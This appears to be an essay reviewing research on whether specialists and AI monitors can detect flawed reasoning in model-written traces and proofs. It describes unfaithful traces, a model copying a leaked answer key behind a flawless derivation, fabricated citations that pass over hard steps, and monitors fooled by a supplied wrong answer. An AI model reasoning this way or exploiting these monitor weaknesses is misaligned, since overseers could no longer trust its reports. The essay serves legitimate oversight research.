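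One of the flawed proofs is meant to show that infinitely many primes leave remainder 1 when divided by 4 (5, 13 and 17 are examples). It assumes there are only finitely many, multiplies them and adds 4. The result also leaves remainder 1, and none of the listed primes divides it. The proof then claims that every number with remainder 1 has a prime factor with remainder 1, which would contradict the assumption. This claim is false because 9 leaves remainder 1, but its only prime factor, 3, leaves remainder 3. Every other step follows, so a reader who checks only the algebra, or who already knows that the theorem is true, can easily miss the false claim.

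All 12 mathematicians rejected all three flawed proofs. The students accepted them in 28 of 54 judgements, about the rate expected from guessing, even though they had good school grades and had taken two semesters of proof-based courses.

The two groups took about the same time overall and spent similar amounts of it on the formulae, but the mathematicians spent longer on the words between the formulae, where most of the logic is. They also moved their eyes between lines about 50% more often, mostly back and forth between neighbouring lines. In the proof about primes, they made an average of 14.9 more of these back-and-forth movements where a line needed a reason that the proof did not state than they made elsewhere, compared with 5.0 more for the students. Most likely, the mathematicians were trying to work out the missing reason and check whether it was true. This is an inference, because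 eye movements show only where a person is looking, but it fits the verdicts.

Mathematicians in earlier interviews had said that they skim a proof for its structure before going into detail. The recordings did not show this. On average, mathematicians first looked at the last line halfway through their reading time. One participant said afterwards that she normally scans a proof first, but she had not done so. The proofs were only a few lines long, and people may read research papers differently. Still, anyone teaching overseers to check arguments should be wary of relying only on what good checkers say they do.

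The mathematicians agreed far less about the other three proofs, which had no obvious mistake, splitting 7 to 5, 5 to 7 and 6 to 6. Some objected to untidy presentation and others to the mathematics. One mathematical objection was that a proof about logarithms never made clear which definitions it started from, so it might be circular.

With so few people, these splits could be due to chance. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, therefore asked 109 research mathematicians about a single argument in undergraduate calculus, and they also disagreed substantially. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument. Those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it. When the researchers showed those who had accepted it an objection that other mathematicians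 had raised, most did not change their minds, which suggests that they had not simply overlooked a problem.

Inglis and colleagues concluded that mathematicians have no single standard of validity. The philosopher Giaquinto (2016) replied that the data do not support such a striking conclusion. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments and found strong agreement on the ones that used standard methods. The participants disagreed about a visual argument and one that relied on a computer, but they regarded both as unusual and expected colleagues to differ. It seems most likely that mathematicians share a standard for ordinary steps and differ over how much an author may leave out.

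A specialist overseeing a model may therefore reject its reasoning trace either because a step is false, which other specialists will confirm, or because they wanted more detail. Reasoning traces leave a lot out, so I expect the second reason to be common. An overseer who is asked only for "valid" or "invalid" cannot indicate which reason they had.

### Explanations that only sound better

Readers who lack the background to test an argument's steps may judge it by how it sounds. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* describes how Weisberg and colleagues tested this with explanations of psychological findings. Half of the explanations gave a real mechanism, and the other half repeated the finding in other words. Each kind came with or without neuroscience that added nothing to the explanation. Novices and students on a neuroscience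 course found the explanations more satisfying with the neuroscience. Neuroscience experts did not, and in some cases preferred them without it.

*Idea Technology and Ideology* summarises a later series of experiments in which people chose between a good explanation and a bad one. They generally chose the good one, except when only the bad one mentioned neuroscience. Any reference to the brain had this effect, even without technical jargon. The irrelevant neuroscience helped bad explanations most, whereas experts thought it made good ones worse.

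Features other than neuroscience can also make an explanation seem better than it is. According to *People’s explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, people prefer explanations that are longer, mention more causes, or attach an empty label to what they are supposed to explain. A reasoning trace can easily have all of these features, so an overseer who doesn't know the subject may find a long trace more satisfying without learning anything more from it.

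Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, tried something similar on people with postgraduate degrees. Eriksson had moved from pure mathematics to social science and suspected that researchers there were too much in awe of mathematics. The 200 participants rated the quality of two published abstracts, one about food sharing and one about job seekers with criminal records, on a scale from 0 to 100. Eriksson had added a sentence with an equation to one of the two, chosen at random. The sentence came from an unrelated paper on reaction times and made no sense in either abstract. The table shows how many points higher, on average, people rated the abstract with the equation.

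| Field of degree | People | Advantage from the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science or technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities or social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |

Experience reading research didn't weaken the effect, which was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read between 10 and 100. That counts against the idea that an overseer can become good at judging reasoning in general just by reading a lot of it. Eriksson didn't test participants' mathematical ability, so something else about a scientific education could explain the difference between fields.

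In the top row, the people best placed to notice the meaningless sentence lowered their ratings by about one point, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. An abstract containing such a sentence deserves a lower mark. They may have seen the equation and ignored it, or assumed that the full paper would explain it. They were rating the research as a whole, and nobody had told them to look for errors. Whatever the reason, they knew enough not to be impressed by the nonsense, which is a smaller achievement than objecting to it.

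### What specialists overlook

In the best-known demonstration of specialists missing something obvious, Drew and colleagues asked 24 experienced radiologists to search five lung scans for nodules, small growths that can be cancerous. In the last scan, they inserted a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* states that 20 of the 24 did not report the gorilla, although eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it.

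Drew and colleagues also gave the task to 25 people with no medical background, and none of them reported the gorilla either, which suggests that the radiologists' training was not the cause. The radiologists were looking for small bright spots and the gorilla was large and dark, so anyone concentrating on the spots might miss it.

*The invisible 800-pound gorilla* provides better evidence that expertise can make people less likely to notice something unexpected. Researchers hid a gorilla in a fingerprint and compared fingerprint examiners with novices. The examiners judged 93% of the pairs of prints correctly, against 69% for the novices, and never declared a false match, which novices did for 24.6% of the non-matching pairs. Yet the examiners were less likely to notice a large gorilla, even though they spent about twice as long on the print (108 seconds against 55). They were presumably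 examining fine detail, as their job requires.

*Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a review, includes experiments in which the unexpected item was clinically important, such as a large breast mass in a scan that the radiologist was checking for something else. The review also notes that finding one abnormality can make a radiologist less likely to find another.

An overseer could make a similar mistake with a reasoning trace. A mathematician checking the algebra line by line might miss a remark that the model had opened the answer key. Finding a wrong sign in line 3 might also make the mathematician less alert to a worse problem in line 20. A second reading with a different question in mind could help, as could a second reader who isn't checking the algebra. These experiments didn't test either remedy on traces.

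Specialists can also get stuck on a solution they already know. In *Why good thoughts block better ones* (2008), Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet gave strong chess players a position with two routes to checkmate, a well-known one in five moves and a less familiar one in three. Players who had spotted the familiar route said they were looking for a shorter one, but their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the familiar one. When the researchers changed the position so that the familiar route no longer worked, strong players did find the shorter one.

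An overseer who knows the standard solution to a problem might read it into a trace that does something else. The players believed they were searching with an open mind, so an overseer's claim to have considered other explanations may be weak evidence that they did.

### When to trust a trained eye

Psychologists long disagreed about how far to trust professional intuition. Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting its failures, while Gary Klein largely studied people with good intuition, such as fire commanders. When they compared their views, they found that they mostly agreed. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* gives two conditions for skilled intuition to develop. The environment must contain regular cues to what is going on, and the person must have enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them.

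A fire commander can meet both conditions. Buildings tend to give signs before they collapse, and the commander soon finds out whether a building collapsed. A trader who picks individual shares does not meet the first condition, because the price already reflects any useful public information. Other fields whose experts predict poorly also fail the first condition.

Whether an overseer of AI meets the first condition depends on the fault. The rules of algebra are the same whichever model wrote the trace, so a mathematician's sense that a step is wrong has a stable basis. Knowledge of how a particular model behaves goes out of date sooner. An overseer might learn that one model becomes oddly brief when it has guessed, and the developer might then replace that model a few months later. The fingerprint trainees who performed as well as qualified examiners had practised for years on fingerprints,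 which do not change in this way.

Models also make mistakes that people seldom make. A teacher who sees a pupil handle a hard step well can reasonably expect the easy steps to be right, but the small models that Puduppully and colleagues trained often did correct arithmetic on the wrong quantity. An unfaithful trace may contain no cue for an expert to notice.

The second condition is harder to meet. Suppose an overseer accepts the pupil's cancelling of the sixes in 16/64 and then learns that 1/4 is correct. The feedback is prompt and clear, but misleading. Psychologists call an environment like this "wicked". Kahneman and Klein borrow the example of an early 20th-century physician who correctly predicted which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues and didn't wash his hands between patients, so he was infecting them himself. An overseer doesn't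 cause a model's errors the way the physician caused infections, but every right answer reached by bad reasoning will strengthen the overseer's trust in that kind of reasoning.

Practice on traces with known faults would give better feedback. A program can check each step in some kinds of problems, and researchers can plant misleading hints, so a trainer could tell overseers at once what they had missed. But overseers might learn to recognize planted faults, which may look different from natural ones, and the cues they learn would still need updating with each new model.

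Skill in one part of a job is also a poor guide to skill in another. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule. Auditors, for example, can be good at judging hard data such as unpaid invoices and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. If overseers have a strong record of judging a model's competence, they and their employers could easily become too confident in their judgement of its conduct.

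An overseer's confidence is a poor guide to whether reasoning is sound. People tend to feel sure when information is consistent, even if it is thin or repetitive. Overseers will therefore tend to feel confident about a trace in which every line agrees with the next, whether or not its starting point is sound.

When cues are weak, a simple statistical rule often does better than a person. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 comparisons, mostly in psychology and medicine, in which the rule was more accurate in 63, people were more accurate in 8, and the rest showed no real difference. In another study, a researcher built a statistical model of each of 29 clinicians' diagnoses, and the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians, whose judgments were inconsistent. One could build a similar model of an overseer's verdicts on traces. But statistical rules need a reliable measure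 of success and fairly stable conditions, and overseers often have neither. People also become less vigilant when an automatic system is in charge, so adding an automatic monitor may weaken the human check behind it.

A more hopeful case, from Klein's side of the argument, involves nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive. At first they couldn't explain how. Researchers asked them about particular incidents in detail and listed the cues they had used, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. A few of the cues were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The researchers confirmed the findings with nurses at a second hospital, then turned the cues into a training programme for new staff.

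People who have read many reasoning traces may have picked up cues of this kind, and some may contradict what a teacher would expect from a human pupil. Interviews about particular incidents could identify these cues. But the nurses could learn from blood tests when they had been right, and an overseer who suspects that a model reached a correct answer for the wrong reason often has no such test.

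## Studies in which specialists mark a model's reasoning step by step

Having specialists read a reasoning trace slowly, line by line, and mark any errors is the nearest equivalent to the nurses' blood test. Several research groups have now collected such marks. Models made most of the errors in this material on their own, so the errors are more realistic than the flaws psychologists plant. But nobody knows in advance where they are, so the specialists' own marks usually have to serve as the answer key.

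### Finding the first false step

The physics study by Yeadon and colleagues comes closest to an overseer's job. Its questions come from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 problems that leading models still often failed when the study began. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered 79 of the physics questions in numbered steps, which gave 237 traces.

For each trace, the researchers recorded whether the final answer was right and which step, if any, was the first to state something false. Omitting a proof did not count as an error, nor did trying an approach and dropping it. A false statement did count, even if the model later corrected it. For example, if a problem drops a body from height R, step 2 of the trace uses 2R, and a separate mistake in step 7 makes the final answer wrong, the first error is in step 2. These rules should prevent one kind of dispute that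 divided the mathematicians at Loughborough, over how much an author may leave out.

Six annotators tried out the scheme on 18 traces. On average, pairs of annotators agreed 93.0% of the time on whether the answer was right and 85.9% of the time on whether the trace contained an error. They agreed on the exact step only 43.4% of the time, or 64.3% if neighbouring steps counted as a match. Two physicists can therefore agree that a derivation is wrong but disagree about where the error is. The annotators also rated each trace's coherence, but the researchers dropped this question because 92.2% of the ratings were the same, so it provided almost no information.

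For the main study, physicists marked 174 of the 237 traces. Separately, Claude Opus 4.8 marked all of them and GPT-5.5 challenged its marks. For the traces covered by both sets of marks, the two sets agreed on whether there was an error 79.3% of the time. Where both included a specific step, it was the same step 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% for steps chosen at random. The lead author settled the disagreements without seeing which labels came from the physicists and which from the models.

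In the final labels, 130 traces have a right answer and no error, 83 have a wrong answer, and 24 have a right answer but an error somewhere in the reasoning. These 24 traces matter most for oversight, but their labels are the least secure because the lead author settled 16 of them.

### What an answer key catches

Suppose a checker knows the right answers and reads only the final answer in each trace. This checker flags all 83 traces with wrong answers and passes the other 154. The hit rate is 83 of 107 flawed traces, or 77.6%, and the false-alarm rate is zero because no sound trace has a wrong answer. The checker therefore achieves a balanced accuracy of (0.776 + 1)/2, or about 0.89, without reading any of the physics. However, the checker misses all 24 flawed traces with correct answers and cannot locate the errors in the other 83.

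That score also depends on how often the models fail, so checking answers becomes a worse test of reasoning as models improve. If the models had given only 10 wrong answers, and had still reached 24 right ones through faulty reasoning, the checker's hit rate would have been 10/34, or 29%, and its balanced accuracy about 0.65.

Most of the 24 errors did little harm. Eight were in lines of thought that the model abandoned or repaired, seven were in side remarks that the answer didn't need, and seven were slips in numbers or algebra that happened not to affect the result. In one of these slips, the model introduced an extra factor twice, and the two copies multiplied to 1.

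Only two traces reached the right answer through an argument that didn't support it. One question asked, among other things, whether fitting a mute to a violin's bridge raises or lowers the resonance frequency. The model answered that the frequency goes down because the amplitude falls, but amplitude is a different quantity. The answer was right because the mute's added mass lowers the frequency. The other question asked how many of a set of values lie below 14. The model wrongly assumed that two of the values were identical. They are about 11.79 and 11.85, but the count was still correct because both are below 14.

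These two mistakes take different amounts of knowledge to catch. A careful reader who knows little about violins could notice that the question is about frequency and the argument is about amplitude. Finding the false assumption in the second trace requires someone who can work out the values, or who knows enough theory to doubt that they must come in identical pairs.

An overseer also has to decide what to look for. The 154 right answers contain 24 errors if every statement in a trace must be true, but only two if the argument just has to support its conclusion. Yeadon and colleagues warn against using two cases to estimate how often a right answer comes with an argument that doesn't support it. The 24 errors are a mixed group, and a low hit rate on them partly reflects errors that many physicists would forgive.

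### How a trusted answer misleads a monitor

Yeadon and colleagues then tested how well eight AI models, used as monitors, could find the errors. The results don't show how well a physicist would do.

When the monitors weren't given the right answer, their balanced accuracy averaged 0.637. The best, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored 0.844, below the 0.89 that an answer key alone would achieve. The worst, a small DeepSeek model, scored 0.525 because it flagged 92% of the sound traces along with 97% of the flawed ones.

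The researchers next gave the monitors the right answer, told them it was known to be correct, and warned them that bad reasoning can still lead to a right answer. Average balanced accuracy rose to 0.796. Nearly all the improvement in catching errors came from traces with wrong answers, where a monitor can detect a problem by comparing the two answers. The hit rate rose by 0.299 on those traces but fell by 0.083 on flawed traces with correct answers, although there were only 24 of these, so the true effect could be zero. The share of flawed traces in which a monitor identified the step containing the error rose only from 26.1% to 37.9%.

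These comparisons involve different traces, and errors behind right answers might be harder to see. The researchers therefore kept each trace the same and changed only the answer presented as correct. For 82 traces with wrong answers, they told seven of the monitors that the wrong answer was right. For 50 sound traces, they presented another model's wrong answer as the correct one.

| Traces | Change in the answer supplied | Change in share flagged (percentage points) |
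|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | None to the true answer | +29.9 |
| Right answer, flawed reasoning | None to the true answer | −8.3 |
| Wrong answer | True answer to the trace's own wrong answer | −65.9 |
| Wrong answer | None to the trace's own wrong answer | −38.9 |
| Sound | True answer to another wrong answer | +58.0 |

A false answer that matched the trace's conclusion made monitors overlook errors they had already found. In 177 cases, a monitor given no answer had correctly identified the step containing the error. Monitors passed the trace in 98 of those cases when told that its wrong answer was correct, but in only two when given the true answer.

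A false answer that conflicted with a sound trace had the opposite effect: it led to new false alarms, for which the monitors usually invented a reason. In 83% of these, they blamed a step in the middle of the reasoning instead of the conclusion. An overseer might well mistake such a specific objection for a real finding.

Monitors that were better at catching wrong answers on their own were no less easily misled when told that a wrong answer was right. For example, Fable 5 flagged 83.3% of the wrong-answer traces when given no answer, but 19.2% when told that the wrong answer was right.

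It is reasonable to defer somewhat to a trusted answer, since a derivation that reaches the right result is more likely to be sound. But the answer keys in this field are not very reliable. Of the 99 questions that the researchers examined closely, 16 had a reference answer that was wrong or made no physical sense. If a model repeats an error in the key, a monitor using that key has a reason to accept the error. An AI grader that checks proofs against a supplied solution might have the same weakness.

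Asking monitors for a verdict before showing them the answer seems to help a little. In another version of the test, each monitor judged the trace without the answer, then saw the answer and could revise its verdict. The monitors correctly identified the step containing the error in 41.8% of the flawed traces, the best result of any version. After seeing the answer, they flagged 93.8% of the wrong-answer traces they had initially passed, but only 18.0% of the flawed traces with correct answers that they had initially passed. A human overseer could easily write down a judgement of the reasoning before looking up the answer. Nobody tested that in this study, and the people who set the labels had the reference answers available. Yeadon and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made subtle errors behind right answers easier to miss.

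### Why engineers agreed more than physicists

In *ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025), fifteen engineers marked 300 solutions by five models. Three engineers from the relevant branch, such as civil or chemical engineering, labelled every step of each solution. The engineers agreed with each other far more than the physicists did.

Gull and colleagues report agreement as kappa, which corrects for chance. If two people agree on a share A of cases and would agree on a share C by chance, kappa is (A − C)/(1 − C), so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The engineers' kappa was 0.966 on final answers and 0.781 on individual steps. When engineers relabelled some of the solutions without seeing their first labels, their agreement with themselves was 0.828, so they agreed with one another almost as well as with themselves.

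The physics agreement figures are not corrected for chance, but they can be roughly converted to kappa, which is. If each annotator in the physics pilot flagged about 45% of traces, as the final labels do, two annotators would agree about half the time by chance, and 85.9% agreement would be a kappa of about 0.72. In the main study, the physicists and the AI models matched on the exact step 51.4% of the time, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.43.

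Some of the gap comes from the groups answering different questions. The engineers judged each step separately, while the physicists had to name the first wrong step. Two physicists who agree that step 5 is wrong therefore still count as disagreeing if only one of them also objects to step 3.

The problems also differed. Gull and colleagues used exam-style questions that usually have a standard solution, generated by a program that computes every intermediate value. Of the 178 wrong steps that the engineers found behind correct answers, 175 were calculation errors, which anyone with a calculator can confirm. In a separate exercise, groups of three engineers classified the errors in 137 wrong answers. Agreement was high overall but lowest for the model that made the most conceptual errors, such as choosing the wrong formula. Specialists probably agree well about arithmetic but less well about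 whether a physical argument holds, so an organisation that measures agreement on routine problems could expect too much of its overseers on hard ones.

The engineers also judged whether each solution's reasoning was sound overall. The correctness of the final answer predicted their verdict almost perfectly (0.974 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction 1). That may be fair, since a small slip that leaves the answer intact hardly makes a solution unsound. But a right answer may instead have made the engineers more lenient, as it did the monitors, and the marks can't be used to tell which explanation is correct.

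Engineers did well in a small test with known faults. Before using the generated problems, Gull and colleagues asked three engineers per branch to review that branch's 30 templates, mixed with four deliberately faulty ones. Each engineer had to solve an example by hand before seeing the worked solution. All fifteen engineers rejected every faulty template they were given. They also found faults in genuine templates, and a majority of the engineers rejected 15 of the 147 that a panel of AI models had passed. The test included only four deliberately faulty templates per branch, and the engineers reviewed worked solutions produced by a program, not reasoning traces written by a model. Solving the problem first may still keep a reader from following someone else's argument uncritically.

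AI judges did much worse on a related task. The researchers took 60 clean solutions and misstated a rule or formula in each without changing any numbers, so every calculation still came out right. Their automatic checks of the numbers flagged none of the altered solutions, and each of four AI judges caught no more than about a third. Catching this kind of mistake still requires someone who knows the rule.

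### Bad arguments for correct verdicts

Programming offers a more direct test of whether specialists can explain the flaw in an argument whose conclusion is correct. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) contains several collections of flawed reasoning with expert notes on the errors. In one collection, readers judge AI-generated arguments that a piece of code does or does not solve a problem. An argument can correctly conclude that the code is broken but attribute the failure to a line that works.

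Programmers were good at deciding whether an argument's verdict on the code was accurate, but found it harder to explain what was wrong with the argument. Their explanations matched the reference explanation 59.6% of the time on a mixed set of flawed arguments, but only 26.4% of the time on arguments that reached the correct verdict for a bad reason. The best AI model's match rate also fell on those arguments, from 76.8% to 40.1%.

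The researchers examined typical failures and found that both people and models often missed subtle errors in arguments with the right conclusion. However, the size of the drop is uncertain because an explanation counted as correct only if an AI model judged that it described the same error as another expert's explanation. A programmer who correctly described one error could therefore be marked wrong if the other expert had described a different real error. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that the low agreement may reflect ambiguity in the task.

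A programmer may be right to distrust an argument without being able to say exactly what is wrong with it, much as a radiologist who has only glimpsed a scan may rightly suspect a problem without being able to identify it. That suspicion is enough to reject the argument, but it is less useful for correcting the model. If the programmer rejects a faulty argument for the wrong reason, training on that feedback could teach the model to avoid what the programmer objected to while keeping the actual fault.

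### Physicians marking rationales

Doctors did some of the earliest work of this kind. *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (Jin et al., 2024) tested an early OpenAI model that could read images, using picture quizzes from the New England Journal of Medicine. The model chose the right diagnosis 81.6% of the time, slightly more often than physicians (77.8%). But physicians who read its explanations found flaws in 35.5% of those it gave for correct diagnoses, most often in the description of the image. The model is long out of date, so the figure has little bearing on current systems, but the study showed that a model could match doctors on a test while misdescribing the images it was diagnosing from.

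One doctor's reading may not be good enough. In a newer study, Recchia and colleagues gave a clinician 222 model-written answers to difficult medical exam questions, of which 62 were correct and 160 flawed. They scored the verdicts with F1, which combines the share of correct answers that a reader passes with the share of passed answers that are correct. The clinician scored 0.548 and the best AI model scored 0.937. Passing every answer without reading it would have scored about 0.44. On the flawed answers, the clinician described the same error as the reference 34.4% of the time, compared with 80.4% for the best model.

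The reference came from several clinicians, so the result partly measures how far one doctor differs from a group. In another part of the same project, three clinicians judged model-written answers about surgery sentence by sentence, and the majority decided. This group did much better, scoring 0.940 and giving a matching explanation for 84.6% of the flawed sentences. The questions were different and there were only 39 flawed sentences, so the gap between the two results can't all be due to having three readers. Judging one sentence at a time may also have helped, because it prevents a reader from skimming.

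A qualified clinician working alone did little better on the exam answers than someone who approved everything. For an employer, a licence to practise medicine may therefore be poor evidence that a person can check a model's medical reasoning, at least on questions selected for being difficult.

### Scientists questioned a system about their own papers

In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) tested what specialists notice in a model's answers about papers they had written, which they should know better than anyone. Ten scientists and engineers with 10 to 45 years of experience, recruited through NASA's Langley Research Center, each chose three of their own papers and asked a question-answering system about them. The system had to cite passages from the papers. It made many errors because it ran on a small open model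 that was already old by then.

The participants built tests into their questions, for example by combining an easy part with a very hard one or by asking something deliberately misleading. One asked how a safety system helps during "nominal operation". The system works only in a crash, so it does nothing in normal operation, but the model missed this. Someone without that knowledge would have had no reason to ask the question or to doubt the reply.

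The scientists then commented aloud as they read each answer for the first time. All ten noticed places where the model had misunderstood their work. One had asked what a diffractive optic is. The model's polished answer covered reflection, refraction, absorption and diffusion but left out diffraction, which is how the device works.

The scientists were much less likely to notice false details in citations, such as invented page numbers or authors. Only one noticed any without help, after spotting a mistake in their own name. After the researchers gave everyone a checklist of error types, eight scientists found false citation details according to the paper's table, although the text names only five. In either case, scientists who knew the material unusually well had at first missed invented facts about it.

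Those figures may overstate how much the checklist helped, because everyone used it on a second look at the same answers and no group took a second look without it. The study also didn't measure false alarms, which matter because a checklist could make specialists more suspicious without making them more accurate, as happened with the fingerprint trainees. But a false page number is easy to confirm, so a checklist still seems a simple way to get specialists to check things they normally wouldn't.

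While developing the checklist, Martin-Boyle and colleagues had two scientists and a specialist in language software describe the errors in 68 answers. Of the 49 kinds of problem they named, 20 were mentioned by both the scientists and the software specialist, 15 only by the scientists, and 14 only by the software specialist. The software specialist focused on issues such as whether the system could extract information from different formats. For one answer, this specialist noted only a lack of detail, while a scientist recognised that it had omitted the main test of an instrument and mentioned only a later one. Three people are too few to generalise from, but the results fit the idea that people who know the subject and people who know models notice different faults.

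### When the markers are the standard

None of these studies can measure how often all of their specialists miss the same error. If every physicist who reads a trace overlooks a false step, the study records the trace as sound and counts a monitor that flags the step as raising a false alarm. More markers would catch errors that one marker misses through carelessness, but not errors that they all miss because they share a blind spot.

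The physicists also mark only whether the reasoning is valid. A model could take its answer from a leaked answer key and write a flawless derivation for it, and they would correctly label the trace as free of errors.

A standard from outside the group of markers would help, and some of these studies had a partial one. The physicists could compare conclusions with published answers, but had to correct the published answers to 14 of the 79 questions. The engineers had a program that computed every number but could not check whether the situation was physically possible. All three engineers responsible for one template had approved it before a late revision. At that revision, one of them objected that the template described compressing organic compounds at temperatures that would destroy them. The revision may have introduced the problem, and the other two engineers approved the revised version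 despite the objection.

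## Mathematicians refereeing proofs written by AI

Mathematicians routinely judge one another's reasoning when they referee papers for journals. In 2026, a project called First Proof asked them to referee proofs written by AI. Many of the problems state a result and ask for a proof, so a bad attempt can end with the same conclusion as a good one, and an answer key is little help in telling them apart.

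### February: the right words and strange mistakes

The first round was informal. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) posted ten questions from their own research. They had proved each one in roughly five pages or less, and they kept the proofs encrypted while anyone could try the questions with AI. They set no marking scheme. A question can have several correct proofs, so a human expert has to judge each attempt on its merits.

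OpenAI and Google posted attempts at all ten problems. Five of OpenAI's proofs and six of Google's seemed correct, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, although experts disagreed about one of Google's. Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* recounts that mathematicians discussed the attempts on a message board, but the organisers soon found that some were nearly impossible to vet. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, said the models had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage".

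Some of the garbage was hard to recognise. A model would overstate a published result it cited, or make its crucial mistake deep inside a tedious calculation. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, said a reader would almost want to protest: "No human who would know what all these words mean would make this mistake!"

Referees normally judge an author's competence by their language, and Abouzaid's remark describes that habit failing. People learn to use a specialised term correctly by working for months or years among mathematicians who use it, and the same work teaches them which claims about it are absurd. When an author uses the vocabulary well, a referee can assume they have avoided the absurd claims, skim the easy passages and concentrate on the places where able people go wrong. A model can pick up the words without learning which claims are absurd, so its mistakes may be in the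 passages a referee would normally skim.

A solution from the second round contained a mistake of this kind. The problem was about four-dimensional boxes, and the first page of the solution stated two inequalities about them. A referee noticed that making every edge of the boxes c times as long multiplies the left-hand side of each inequality by c⁴ and the right-hand side by c⁵. Both inequalities were therefore false, because two quantities that grow at different rates cannot stay in the same order at every size. For example, a cube's volume in cubic metres exceeds its surface area in square metres only if its edges are longer than 6 metres.

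Checking how quantities scale takes no special knowledge of the field, and physicists do it out of habit. This favours referred expertise, because a reader from a neighbouring subject who isn't reassured by the vocabulary might find a scaling mistake sooner than a specialist who is.

### June: thirty referees and four grades

Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) introduced formal grading in the second round, described in *First Proof Second Batch*. Nature described it as the first test to combine research-level problems that were not in the models' training data with formal grading by mathematicians.

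Four AI systems attempted ten new problems. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the others were harnesses, which are programs that call a model many times and check its work. A technical fault left one system without a solution to one problem, so there were 39 solutions to grade. The organisers replaced the systems' names with those of animals and recruited 30 specialists, three for each problem, from the problem contributors' suggestions. Two or three specialists read each solution. They met at Harvard and could ask one another to clarify the mathematics, but each had to judge the solutions independently. The editors then combined the reports on each solution into a single grade.

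| Grade | Meaning | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Any disagreement is about style | 5 |
| Minor revisions | A few errors that are easy to correct | 12 |
| Major revisions | A flaw in carrying out the strategy that would take significant work to fix | 3 |
| Reject | A strategy with no clear prospect of repair | 19 |

Correct proofs with poor writing or citations could also get "minor revisions", because the organisers did not allow a lower rating for a correct and comprehensible solution.

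Some referees were unsure how to tell minor revisions from major ones, so the organisers gave them a test for solutions that contained an error or gap. A revision was minor if the referee was so confident a mathematician who knew the area could fix the problem that nobody would need to check the correction. To judge this, the referee has to imagine the repair, as Barish did with the noise in LIGO's detectors, and not just see that a step is wrong.

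If the top two grades count as passes, 17 solutions passed, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. Five of the 19 rejected solutions included a statement that they were incomplete, so referees could read them less closely than solutions that looked like finished proofs.

### Passing over the hard step

The referees repeatedly reported solutions that explained the routine parts of an argument in meticulous detail but passed over the hardest step, either by calling it standard or by citing a paper that did not support it. One solution that passed even explained why (d − 1) − b equals d − b − 1.

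One solution to a problem about matroids, structures that generalise linear independence, was lucidly written and spent a lot of space on the easy material. It covered the crucial step in one vague paragraph that appealed to standard arguments and cited important works unrelated to that step. Another solution trivially deduced the result from a theorem it attributed to a paper by Larry Guth, who had contributed the problem. The theorem was essentially the problem itself, and Guth's paper contains no such statement.

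Two solutions to a probability problem relied on lemmas that did not seem to appear in the sources they cited. The referees constructed a counterexample to a lemma in one solution. For the other, they pointed out that a slightly weaker version of one lemma is a form of an unproved conjecture.

The subtlest example came from a problem about whether a certain random process can have more than one equilibrium. A similar question arises for a ball that wanders at random over a billiard table without ever falling into the pocket, but stays in the pocket forever if it starts there. Wandering over the table is one equilibrium and sitting in the pocket is another. Under the first equilibrium, the pocket has probability zero, so the ball spreads out over the table from "almost every" starting point even though it never leaves the pocket if it starts there. Spreading out from almost every starting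 point in this sense therefore doesn't rule out the second equilibrium.

One solution cited a theorem that holds for almost every starting point as if it held for every starting point. The solution had called this stronger property the "key point", so the part that needed proof rested on a false citation. The earlier argument that an equilibrium exists was correct. All three referees recommended rejection, and Abouzaid and colleagues comment that a non-expert would find the error hard to isolate.

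Mathematicians normally leave steps out of proofs, and many of the steps they call standard really are. They also usually explain most carefully what they found hardest, so the amount of detail in a human proof gives a rough idea of where the difficulty lies. In many of these AI solutions, the detail was in the easier parts and the hard step was passed over. Someone checking line by line would find pages of correct work followed by an appeal to standard arguments, and could object only if they knew that those arguments don't prove everything the proof needs.

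Some contributors wrote this kind of knowledge down before the test. For the matroid problem, Sam Payne and Jidong Wang listed three steps: realising that the answer is yes, constructing a map, and verifying that the map goes where it should. They gave a sufficiently advanced AI system a 60–70% chance of managing the first two steps but only a 40–50% chance of a clear and correct verification. None of the four solutions passed. One tried to prove a false statement, and the other three had major gaps in their justification. With a list like this, a less expert overseer would at least know where to look, although nobody in First Proof tested that.

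### Agreeing on the gap but not the grade

The referees disagreed about another solution to the matroid problem. The proof depended on a claim that one of its equations describes a "flag of valuated matroids", roughly a nested chain of matroids with numbers attached. The solution presented this as a known fact and cited two works, but the referees recognised that one proves only a special case and the other is irrelevant. They also knew that the claim appears nowhere in the literature. An outsider can check whether a cited paper contains a theorem, but will find it much harder to establish that no paper does.

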